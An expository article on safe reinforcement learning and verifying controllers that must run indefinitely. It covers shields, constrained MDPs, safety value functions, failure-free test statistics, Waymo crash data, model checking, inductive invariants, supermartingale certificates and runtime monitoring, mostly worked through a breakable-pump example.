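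This takes far more steps when a state has many dimensions. With n dimensions, the regret bound over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the average shortfall that the bound allows takes 16 times as many steps for n = 1, but about 69 billion times as many for n = 17, the number of values that describe the state of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, lets a mentor explore for it, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee outperformed its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor therefore doesn't have to be as good as the agent will become, which makes the approach more practical than imitation alone.

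### Blocking actions that could lead to failure

If engineers can write down what the machine might do, they can automate the advisor's veto. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduces a *shield*, a program that sits between the learner and the machine and allows only actions after which the shield can still prevent failure.

Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and flows in only while the valve is open, at 1 to 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds after each switch. The learner's task is to reduce the heating energy, which depends on the water level in some unknown way.

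The software computes the safe set by working backwards:

1. It marks every level outside the limits as lost.
2. It marks a state as lost if, whatever the controller does, some possible inflow and outflow lead to a lost state.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more lost states.

For whole litres, this gives:

| Seconds the valve must still keep its setting | Lowest safe level with the valve closed | Highest safe level with the valve open |
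|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 1 | 2 | 97 |
| 2 | 3 | 95 |
| 3 | 4 | 93 |

If the valve closes when the tank holds 3 litres, the tank could be empty three seconds later. The shield therefore lets the learner close the valve only at 4 litres or more and open it only at 93 litres or less. Within those limits, the learner can explore freely from its first step.

The shield needs a model of everything the machine might do, but it doesn't need the probabilities or the heating costs. For the original pump, the model only has to include the fact that fast mode can break the pump and steady mode can't. The safe set then consists of the ready and resting states, and the shield blocks fast mode whether it breaks the pump once in a thousand steps or once in a billion.

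Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct as long as the real system stays within the model. If the tank's inflow can sometimes reach 3 litres per second, which is more than the model allows, opening the valve at 93 litres can make the tank overflow. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some system that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out.

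The shield has to stay in place after training, because a learner whose unsafe choices were always replaced has never seen their consequences and may keep making them. A safety shield also can't make the controller do its job, since a controller can keep a pump from breaking by leaving it switched off.

A strict shield is too restrictive for many machines. If the model includes even a small chance that steady mode also breaks the pump, no state is safe and the shield forbids every action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that unconditional guarantees are often too conservative, and presents a method that permits some risk. The method assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

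A controller can stay within a risk limit on every step and still eventually cause a failure. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes, for each action in the states the system could soon reach, the highest probability of avoiding a violation over the next k steps. For one fast step of the pump followed by steady mode, that probability is 0.999. If the engineer allowed every action that scored at least 0.99, the shield would allow fast mode on every step, and a controller that kept using it would eventually break the pump. A limit of 1% on the risk over the whole run would allow only ten fast steps in total, but the shield would have to count them.

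When the probabilities are unknown, a shield built from estimates can also allow unsafe actions. After 500 fast steps without a breakdown, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the failure rate is zero, and a shield built on that estimate would allow fast mode. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds the shield from ranges of plausible probabilities, with a PAC guarantee that the ranges contain the true values. The method requires knowing either which transitions are possible or p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. Somebody has to collect the samples before the shield exists, so this must happen where a breakdown is tolerable.

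### Why a low average cost is not "never"

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning doesn't block actions at all. It uses a constrained MDP, which adds a cost to each step and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays below a limit d. A common method maximises

return − λ (cost − d)

and raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. In effect, the software adjusts the penalty for a breakdown by trial and error, so the engineer doesn't have to choose it.

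The engineer still has to decide how to charge for a breakdown. The table shows the expected cost of the pump's two policies under four rules:

| Cost rule | Always steady | Always fast, fails 1 in 1,000 | Always fast, fails 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the breakdown, discounted with γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 1 at the breakdown, averaged over all steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at the breakdown, total | 0 | 1 | 1 |
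| 1 on every broken step, averaged over all steps | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With discounting, a policy that is certain to destroy the pump can satisfy a limit of 0.1. Averaging the number of breakdowns is worse, because a pump that breaks permanently adds only one breakdown to an infinite run, so the average is zero. The last two rules use the probability that the pump ever breaks, which is what the engineer wanted to limit. But for a mode that hasn't failed yet, no finite amount of data can establish whether that probability is 0 or 1.

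A limit on the average breakdown rate can allow many breakdowns, even when the average is easy to measure. In the repairable pump example, where each repair takes 100 steps, always running the pump fast breaks it about 900 times in a million steps and still meets a limit of one breakdown per thousand steps.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods bound an expected cost, so they give only probabilistic guarantees. Meeting the constraint throughout learning is harder still. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), results on constrained learning without outside help assume that the agent already knows a policy that satisfies the constraints by a margin, is reset periodically and observes the safety costs.

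### Limiting the probability instead

An engineer can also directly limit the probability of violating a requirement. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, maximise the probability of satisfying one ω-regular objective while keeping the probability of satisfying another above a threshold.

A simple example shows why a single formula isn't enough. An agent should reach a target and avoid unsafe states. Action a is always safe and reaches the target half the time. Action b has a 40% chance of leading to an unsafe state, but it is more likely than a to satisfy the combined formula "reach the target and never be unsafe", so the best policy for that formula always picks b. If the engineer instead requires at least a 90% probability of staying safe and maximises the chance of reaching the target, the best policy picks b only a quarter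 of the time, which makes the total risk of entering an unsafe state 10%.

When the requirements concern what happens infinitely often, the agent may again have to toss one coin at the start instead of randomising at each step. For example, suppose a robot keeps passing a junction where it can enter a room or go round it. Its objective is to enter the room infinitely often, but in at least 90% of runs it must eventually stop entering.

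A robot that enters with any fixed probability above zero violates the constraint, and one that never enters scores 0. But a robot can score 0.1 and meet the constraint exactly if it chooses once, at the start, between always entering (with probability 0.1) and never entering (with probability 0.9).

Wagner and colleagues prove that if the state includes the automata for both requirements, some mixture of two stationary policies (policies that depend only on the current state) is always optimal. A constrained discounted problem, however, always has an optimal stationary policy, so an algorithm that solves such problems with γ ever closer to 1 could miss the mixture.

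Translating the two requirements separately into average reward also fails, because the earlier reward machine of Le, Wagner and colleagues can give no reward to some successful runs. This is harmless with a single objective, since some optimal policy still receives full reward, but with two requirements the only good policies may produce such unrewarded runs. Wagner and colleagues solve this with a pair of reward machines that share a memory and make the agent declare which end component it will stay in.

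Their learning algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and computes the best mixture by linear programming. Both the constraint violation and the shortfall in the objective go to zero in the limit, though no PAC guarantee is possible. The algorithm must try every action in every state infinitely often, for instance by random exploration with resets, so an engineer with one breakable pump can't use it directly. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, as seems right for a pump that supplies a hospital, a single stationary policy is enough and the robot doesn't need the coin.

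### Learning a value for safety

Shields need a model and constrained MDPs add up costs. A third approach, from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, learns the worst moment still to come. The engineer defines a safety margin g(s), which is negative in failed states and otherwise measures the distance from failure. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the system will ever have from then on, if the controller does its best and any disturbance does its worst:

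V(s) = min { g(s), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(s′) }

In the tank example, let the margin be the distance in litres from the nearer limit. At 3 litres, with the valve shut for another three seconds, the margin is 2, but the safety value is −1 because the level could fall to zero. A long safe stretch can't offset one failure in the safety value, as it can in an average.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure forever. It consists of the states whose safety value isn't negative, and for the tank it is the same as the shield's safe set.

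To make this learnable by repeated updates, researchers add a discount factor. The version that Rao and colleagues use also takes an expected value over random transitions:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), expected V(s′) }

For the pump, let the margin be 1 while it works and −1 once it is broken. The always-fast policy then has a safety value of 0.82 at γ = 0.99, which wrongly marks it as safe, and −0.82 at γ = 0.9999. The sign changes at about γ = 0.999, the same threshold as for ordinary discounted reward. One fast step followed by steady mode forever scores about 0.998 at either discount factor, so comparing single actions would reveal almost no danger. To get a negative value, the engineer has to model the breakdown as a disturbance that an opponent can trigger on any fast step, which requires knowing that fast mode can break the pump.

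Safety values often serve as a filter that overrides a separately trained policy near the edge of the safe set. Rao and colleagues object that the controller becomes jittery when that policy keeps pushing towards the edge. Their unified Bellman operator combines safety and reward in one value:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min { r, g(s) } + γ min { r + expected best Q(s′), safety value of (s, a) }

(The full version also includes an adversarial disturbance.) The safety value caps how much future reward can count, so high reward later can't make up for an action's negative safety value. The learner estimates the safety value of the current policy and updates that estimate with larger steps than it uses for Q, so that it keeps up as the policy changes.

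The cap must not interfere with safe actions, so the engineer multiplies the margin by a large constant K. The pump's always-steady policy has a value of about 50 at γ = 0.99, and capping it at an unscaled safety value of 1 would cut off most of that. The proof requires K to be at least 101 here, and at least 10,001 at γ = 0.9999. If the safe policies come closer to failure, K must be proportionally larger.

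For finite tables, Rao and colleagues prove that once the learned values are close enough to values that give a safe policy, further learning keeps them there and leads to the highest reward possible within the safe set. This doesn't guarantee safe exploration from scratch. The proof also assumes that every action that could leave the safe set has a clearly negative safety value. The pump violates this assumption unless the engineer models breakdowns as an opponent's choice.

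They then tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated robot tasks with an adversary pushing the robot towards failure. The comparison methods included a safety filter and two methods that adjust λ with a cost limit of zero. The table gives mean reward per test run for four of the tasks, with mean cost in brackets:

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO with λ | SAC with λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
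| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker2d | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| HalfCheetah with speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Walker2d with speed limit, second version | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

JointSAC gave up some reward on two of these tasks but had almost no violations on any of the 11, which is impressive for a method that starts without a known safe set. Violations still occur, though. If each Hopper violation has a cost of 1, the chance of 100 consecutive test runs without a violation is only about 5%. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee, that K needs tuning by hand, and that the method requires a well-defined margin and full observation of the state.

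### When the machine changes

A controller that runs for years has to adapt to changes in the machine, but it may stop behaving safely as it learns. Coursey and colleagues tested this with three simulated robots. A HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant lost legs and got them back every million steps, under a constant speed limit. A robot arm switched between closing a tap, pushing a button and shutting a drawer every two million steps, and was supposed to avoid tipping a coffee mug in its way.

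Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one remedy for forgetting. After each task, it estimates how much each network weight mattered and penalises later changes to the important ones. Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. The table compares it with ordinary PPO, PPO plus EWC, and two methods for constrained MDPs, CPO and CPPO-PID. Forgetting is the reward lost between leaving a task and returning to it, as a fraction of the reward range.

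| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

When the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, CPO's safety violations jumped, although the mug and the rule about it stayed the same. The violations jumped again when the button task returned. The second jump is better evidence that CPO had forgotten how to do that task safely, since the first may have happened because the new task took the arm along a path it hadn't practised.

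Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14% of the arm's tasks, and an arm that hardly attempts its task is unlikely to tip the mug. On HalfCheetah, where the task was easier, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and still earned more reward than the two constrained methods. The arm's costs varied so much between training runs that the smaller differences in the last column mean little.

Two attempts to protect safety without changing the reward failed. In one, EWC gave less protection to weights associated with high costs, so that the network could forget unsafe behaviour. On HalfCheetah, this lowered the cost only from 6,423 to 6,294. In the other, Coursey and colleagues added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the penalty probably had no effect, rather than being too weak, as they suggest.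 This would happen if the software treated recorded costs as constants when it computed the weight updates.

These experiments are also easier than the pump problem because the agent always knows when the task changes, the constraints only have to hold on average, and the arm can in principle set the mug upright again. Coursey and colleagues leave open how to handle constraints that the agent must never violate.

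Further training wouldn't erase a shield's rules, because they aren't stored in the network's weights. But the rules describe the pump as it was when the engineer wrote them. If wear makes steady mode dangerous too, the shield will keep allowing it until somebody updates its model of the pump.

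## Judging a controller that must run forever

After training, the engineer turns off exploration and must decide whether to leave the controller running. The obvious first step is to run it for a while and see whether the pump breaks.

### What a failure-free test shows

Suppose each step breaks the pump with the same probability p, independently of the other steps. The pump then passes a test of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Under the always-fast policy, it passes a 200-step test 82% of the time but a 3,000-step test only 5% of the time.

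Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives about 3/n. After n steps without a failure, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a pump with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Steps without a failure | Time for one pump at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
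| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A thousand pumps running side by side could finish the last test in 35 days. If one of them broke, supporting the same claim would take about 4.7 billion steps.

The pump must also fail much less often than the rate in the table to have a good chance of passing. A pump that averages one failure per billion steps has only a 5% chance of passing the longest test. For a 95% chance, it must average no more than about one failure per 58 billion steps.

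This arithmetic concerns one fixed policy, so it is simpler than the sample bounds for learning, but it still depends on several assumptions.

- **Independence.** Suppose a factory makes pumps in batches, and a bad weld affects either a whole batch or none of it. Testing a thousand pumps from one batch then provides little more evidence about bad welds than testing one.
- **Unchanged conditions.** Take the pump whose bearing fails after 5,000 steps. A thousand new pumps could each pass a 200-step test, for a total of 200,000 steps and an apparent failure rate below 1 in 67,000. At that rate, about 93% of pumps would survive 5,000 steps, but in fact none survives much longer than that.
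- **Representative tests.** A test in a heated workshop provides no evidence about frost. Running it for longer only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate in heated workshops.

### When "forever" has to become a number

The bound 3/n never reaches zero, however long the test. If the risk of breaking at every step is at least some fixed positive amount, however small, the pump eventually breaks with probability 1, as it does in fast mode.

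A risk that shrinks fast enough is an exception. For example, if the risk on step n were 1/(n + 1)², the pump would survive forever with probability 1/2. But few machines become safer with age that quickly.

Most real machines therefore satisfy "never break" with probability 0 under every policy, so engineers can't use that requirement to tell a good controller from a bad one. They have to set a weaker requirement, such as a 99% chance of surviving a mission of stated length.

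Another option is to state the mean time to failure, which is 1/p when the rate is constant. This number is easy to misread because only 37% of pumps last that long, and a pump with a mean time to failure of 100 years has about a 10% chance of breaking in its first ten years.

When a mission has a fixed length, an engineer can easily calculate how much testing is needed. To show with 95% confidence that a pump has a 90% probability of surviving its mission, the engineer needs 29 complete missions without a failure. Showing 99% takes 299 missions, and 99.9% takes 2,995. Running a thousand pumps for 30 days is equivalent to about eight ten-year missions. If none of the pumps breaks, the engineer can claim a ten-year survival probability of at least 69%.

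### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis have produced enough data to apply these statistics. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. If the crashes are independent, a 95% interval around 182 runs from about 157 to 210, so chance can't explain the difference. For crashes with serious injuries, the company's figures imply about three, against 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Three crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but even the upper end of the interval, about nine, would be a reduction of around 85%.

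The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar figure. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

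This is strong evidence that the cars had fewer injury crashes than people did on the roads where they drove, but it didn't show how they would handle freeway construction. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway on November 5, 2026. In a separate incident, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

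One reason the mileage record was a poor guide to this problem is its limited coverage of freeways. The human benchmarks exclude them, and Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public in California only since November 2025. It allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The other reason is that the record counts crashes, and the company said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A car that drives through a closed construction zone without hitting anything slightly improves the crash rate, because it adds miles but no crash.

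Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles also change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles already driven. After similar incidents in May 2026, the company made corrections, but regulators said its cars kept entering construction zones. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) describes a May recall over driving on flooded roads and a June recall of nearly 3,900 cars over entering construction zones.

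Suppose an assessor counted only the miles since the latest software release. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the 3/n rule the new version would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was better.

Before each release, Waymo makes a separate, structured argument, called a safety case, that its cars are safe enough. It doesn't treat the record as proof of this.

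### Checking a learned policy against a model

With a model of the system, an engineer can calculate the satisfaction probability instead of estimating it from tests. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Mungojerrie*, describe a tool that does this for learned policies. During training, the learner only interacts with the model step by step, as it would with a real machine. The check afterwards uses the whole model:

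1. The tool fixes the learned action in every state of the product of model and automaton. The agent has no choices left, so the product becomes a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines the next state.
2. A model checker finds the groups of states that the chain keeps revisiting and never leaves, and picks out those that contain an accepting transition.
3. It solves a set of linear equations for the probability of reaching one of the accepting groups. The answer is the policy's satisfaction probability.

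For the always-steady pump, the only such group consists of ready and resting. It contains a delivery, so the answer is 1. For the always-fast pump, the only group is the broken state, which contains no delivery, so the answer is 0. The result would be the same if fast mode failed once in a billion steps, and the engineer could get it without waiting 95 years.

One of the tool's examples shows the equations at work. A gambler has 5 units, bets on fair coin tosses and wants to reach 7, but gives up on falling to 1 unit for the second time. The learned policy avoids having 1 unit at all. One policy that does this bets 2 units when the gambler has 5, 3 when the gambler has 3, and 1 when the gambler has 6. If v₅, v₃ and v₆ are the probabilities of success from those amounts, then

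v₅ = ½ + ½v₃,  v₃ = ½v₆,  v₆ = ½ + ½v₅

The solution is v₅ = 5/7, which is the best achievable probability.

The check can also expose training that went wrong. Hahn and colleagues trained Q-learning for 2,000 episodes on a model with two long chains of states, using two automata for the same requirement. With one automaton, Q-learning reliably found a policy that succeeds with probability 1. With the other, most of the learned policies succeeded with probability 0.5, because a long stretch of misleading observations could lead the agent to commit too early.

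This kind of model checking needs a finite model and, like training in a simulator, can't detect failures that are missing from the model.

### Settling an infinite run in one step

A controller that reads continuous sensors has infinitely many possible states, so a model checker can't list them. The engineer can instead look for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that meets three conditions:

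- The system starts in the set.
- From any state in the set, every possible next state is also in the set.
- The set contains no failed states.

If all three hold, the system can never fail, because no single step can take it out of the set. A shield's safe set is one such set, and for the always-steady pump the safe set is {ready, resting}.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) gives a continuous example in which a number x starts at 100 and must never fall below −1. On each step the controller halves x, and then random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 is added. The interval from −0.2 to 100 is an inductive invariant, because from anywhere in it the next value is at least 0.5 × (−0.2) − 0.1 = −0.2 and at most 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 = 50.1.

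Those two calculations cover every future step. The hard part is finding the right set. The interval from −0.1 to 100 fails the check because x can move from −0.1 to −0.15, even though the system is just as safe, so a failed check may mean only that the engineer needs a different set.

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, were the first to automate this search for neural networks controlling a dynamical system. Their software starts from the possible initial states and calculates a region that contains every state reachable in one step, then two, and so on. It rounds each region outwards to a simpler shape. If a new region lies within the earlier ones and none contains a failed state, the software has found an invariant. If a region contains a failed state, the result is inconclusive, because the rounding may have added that state.

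The choice of shape matters. In a cruise-control task, one car follows another, and both positions grow without limit. Boxes were too coarse and included crashes that couldn't happen. Octagons were precise enough to exclude those crashes, but they kept moving down the road with the cars, so the search never ended. A hand-designed shape that recorded the distance between the cars and ignored their absolute positions solved both problems.

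| Task | Variables | Controllers proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 11 of 11 | 40–47 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with sensor noise | 6 | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | 4 | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | 4 | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

The controllers had trained in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, or 8,000 for the cart-pole, so the proofs cover far longer runs than any in training. But the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and most of the cruise-control proofs failed with a small amount of sensor noise.

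### Certificates for systems with chance

An invariant must hold under every possible disturbance, however unlikely. To take probabilities into account, an engineer can instead define a function that assigns a number to each state and check how that number changes on average in one step. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that such functions, called supermartingale certificates, can establish safety, reachability and general ω-regular requirements.

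A certificate for safety is called a barrier function. Its value B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every failed state, and must not rise on average. The probability of ever failing is then at most B's starting value.

Take the policy that runs the pump fast for ten steps and then steady forever. Let B be 1 when the pump is broken and 0.001k when it works and has k fast steps left. After a fast step, the expected value of B is

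0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.001(k − 1)

which is never more than 0.001k. Once the pump is in steady mode, B stays at 0. It starts at 0.01, so the chance that the pump ever breaks is at most 1%. For always fast, the same condition forces B to start at 1 or more, which gives no guarantee.

To certify that a system visits its target states infinitely often, a proof can assign each state a number that is never negative. The number must fall by at least a fixed amount, on average, on every step outside the target states, but it may rise again at the target. Since it can't fall below zero, the system must keep returning to the target.

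For example, suppose the repairable pump always runs fast and the crew completes a repair with probability 0.01 on each step, so a repair takes 100 steps on average. Let W be 0 when the pump is ready and 100 when it is broken. After one step in the broken state, the expected value of W is 0.99 × 100 = 99, a drop of 1. This proves that the pump delivers infinitely often, although it also keeps breaking. On the original pump, W never falls after a breakdown, so no certificate exists for always running fast.

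Abate and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can produce these certificates as a by-product. The policy receives a reward of 1 in the target states, and V is its discounted value with discount factor γ. If the policy keeps returning to the target, and the expected time to get there is bounded, then 1/(1 − γ) − V is a valid certificate.

For the always steady policy at γ = 0.99, V is 50.25 when the pump is ready and 49.75 when it is resting. The certificate is therefore 49.75 when ready and 50.25 when resting, and it falls by 0.5 on every rest. Under always fast, V is 0 once the pump breaks, so the certificate stays at 100 forever and fails the check. The check judges both policies correctly, even though discounting at γ = 0.99 ranks them in the wrong order.

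They tested the idea on a slippery 20-by-20 grid with eight requirements. For each requirement, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. All eight policies that satisfy their requirement with probability 1 produced valid certificates. None of the other eight did, including one with a satisfaction probability of 0.83. The PRISM model checker confirmed every result.

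They had the full model and calculated the values exactly. They left neural networks and continuous states for future work, and in May 2026 they knew of no data-driven method for building certificates for ω-regular requirements in general. Neural certificates existed for narrower goals, such as reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. In October 2026, Giacobbe and colleagues used a benchmark set whose neural part consists of 16 pairs of controllers and certificates that Badings and colleagues had published in 2025. Proofs of this kind are still far from covering a driverless car.

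### Monitoring with no end date

A proof holds only while the real system behaves like the model, so somebody has to keep checking after deployment. Ordinary statistical tests don't suit this because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. If an engineer tests each month's data separately at the 95% level and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 40% after ten months and 99.8% after ten years.

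Bongers, writing in the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2026, describes an alternative called a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a chosen probability, such as 95%, that all of them contain the true value. The engineer can therefore look at the data as often as desired and stop at any time.

Bongers uses these sequences to estimate a new policy's performance from data collected under an old one. This is difficult for long runs: if the two policies have an independent 90% chance of agreeing at each step, only about 0.003% of 100-step runs match the new policy throughout. The sequences are also approximations that need large samples, so they probably work poorly for failures that have occurred only once or twice.

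Treating monitoring as a betting game also gives a guarantee without an end date. Suppose the owner of a large fleet of pumps replaces each one that breaks and claims that they fail at most once in 10,000 steps. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money, which is multiplied by 10 at each failure and by about 0.9991 at each step without one.

If the claim is true, the money can't grow on average. At exactly one failure in 10,000 steps, the expected multiplier is 0.0001 × 10 + 0.9999 × 0.9991 = 1. If the alarm is set at 20 units, Ville's inequality therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, even if the monitor runs forever. Two failures in the first 1,700 steps would trigger the alarm.

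This monitor can detect a problem only after pumps break. Giacobbe and colleagues instead bet against the certificate, which can reveal a problem before anything fails. In their example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance a quarter of the time. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. On a slope the robot slips more often, so the certificate's condition no longer holds.

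A single slip proves nothing, since the robot also slips on flat ground. With a stake of one half, each slip multiplies the monitor's money by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. On average, the money stays the same if the robot slips a quarter of the time and grows by 12.5% per step if it slips half the time.

Several versions of the monitor were tested, with 50 runs per setting and a 5% limit on false alarms. When a heating system lost 12% of its heating power, a version that gave more weight to past observations from similar states raised the alarm in every run, after a median of 732 observations. When the loss was 8%, it again raised the alarm in every run, but after a median of 3,043 observations. Versions that ignored similarity detected none of these faults.

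Small faults were harder to detect. When a controller lost 5% of its corrective force, the certificate's condition failed on every step, but every version of the monitor missed the fault in more than half of the runs. When the monitor tested only whether the certificate had stopped falling on average, its best version raised an alarm in 43% of runs on the 16 neural controllers under changed conditions. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds.

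An alarm doesn't prove that the controller will fail, either. On a gentle slope the robot still reaches its target with probability 1, although the original proof no longer applies.

### The order of an assessment

The cheapest evidence should come first, and the tests should concentrate on what a proof leaves open. For the pump, an assessor could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the claim.** "Never breaks" requires a proof, while "survives ten years with probability 99%" could in principle rest on tests. The owner has to choose, because the choice depends on what a breakdown would cost.
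2. **Try to break it.** Long runs in difficult conditions, such as frost or low voltage, may reveal a failure within days. That would save the effort of attempting a proof.
3. **Prove what the model allows.** A model checker is enough for the three-state pump. A controller with continuous sensors needs an invariant or a certificate.
4. **Test the proof's assumptions.** The proof for always steady depends on steady mode being unable to break the pump. Taking the gearbox apart may provide better evidence about that than another million steps.
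5. **Bound the remaining risks.** Failures outside the model, such as a burst pipe, still need test statistics and a stated mission length.
6. **Set up the monitor before deployment.** The assessor also has to decide what happens after an alarm. A pump can switch to a backup, but a car on a freeway can't simply stop.

If the engineer retrains the controller, the proof no longer applies and the count of failure-free steps returns to zero. The assessor has to repeat the work from the second step before the new version takes over.
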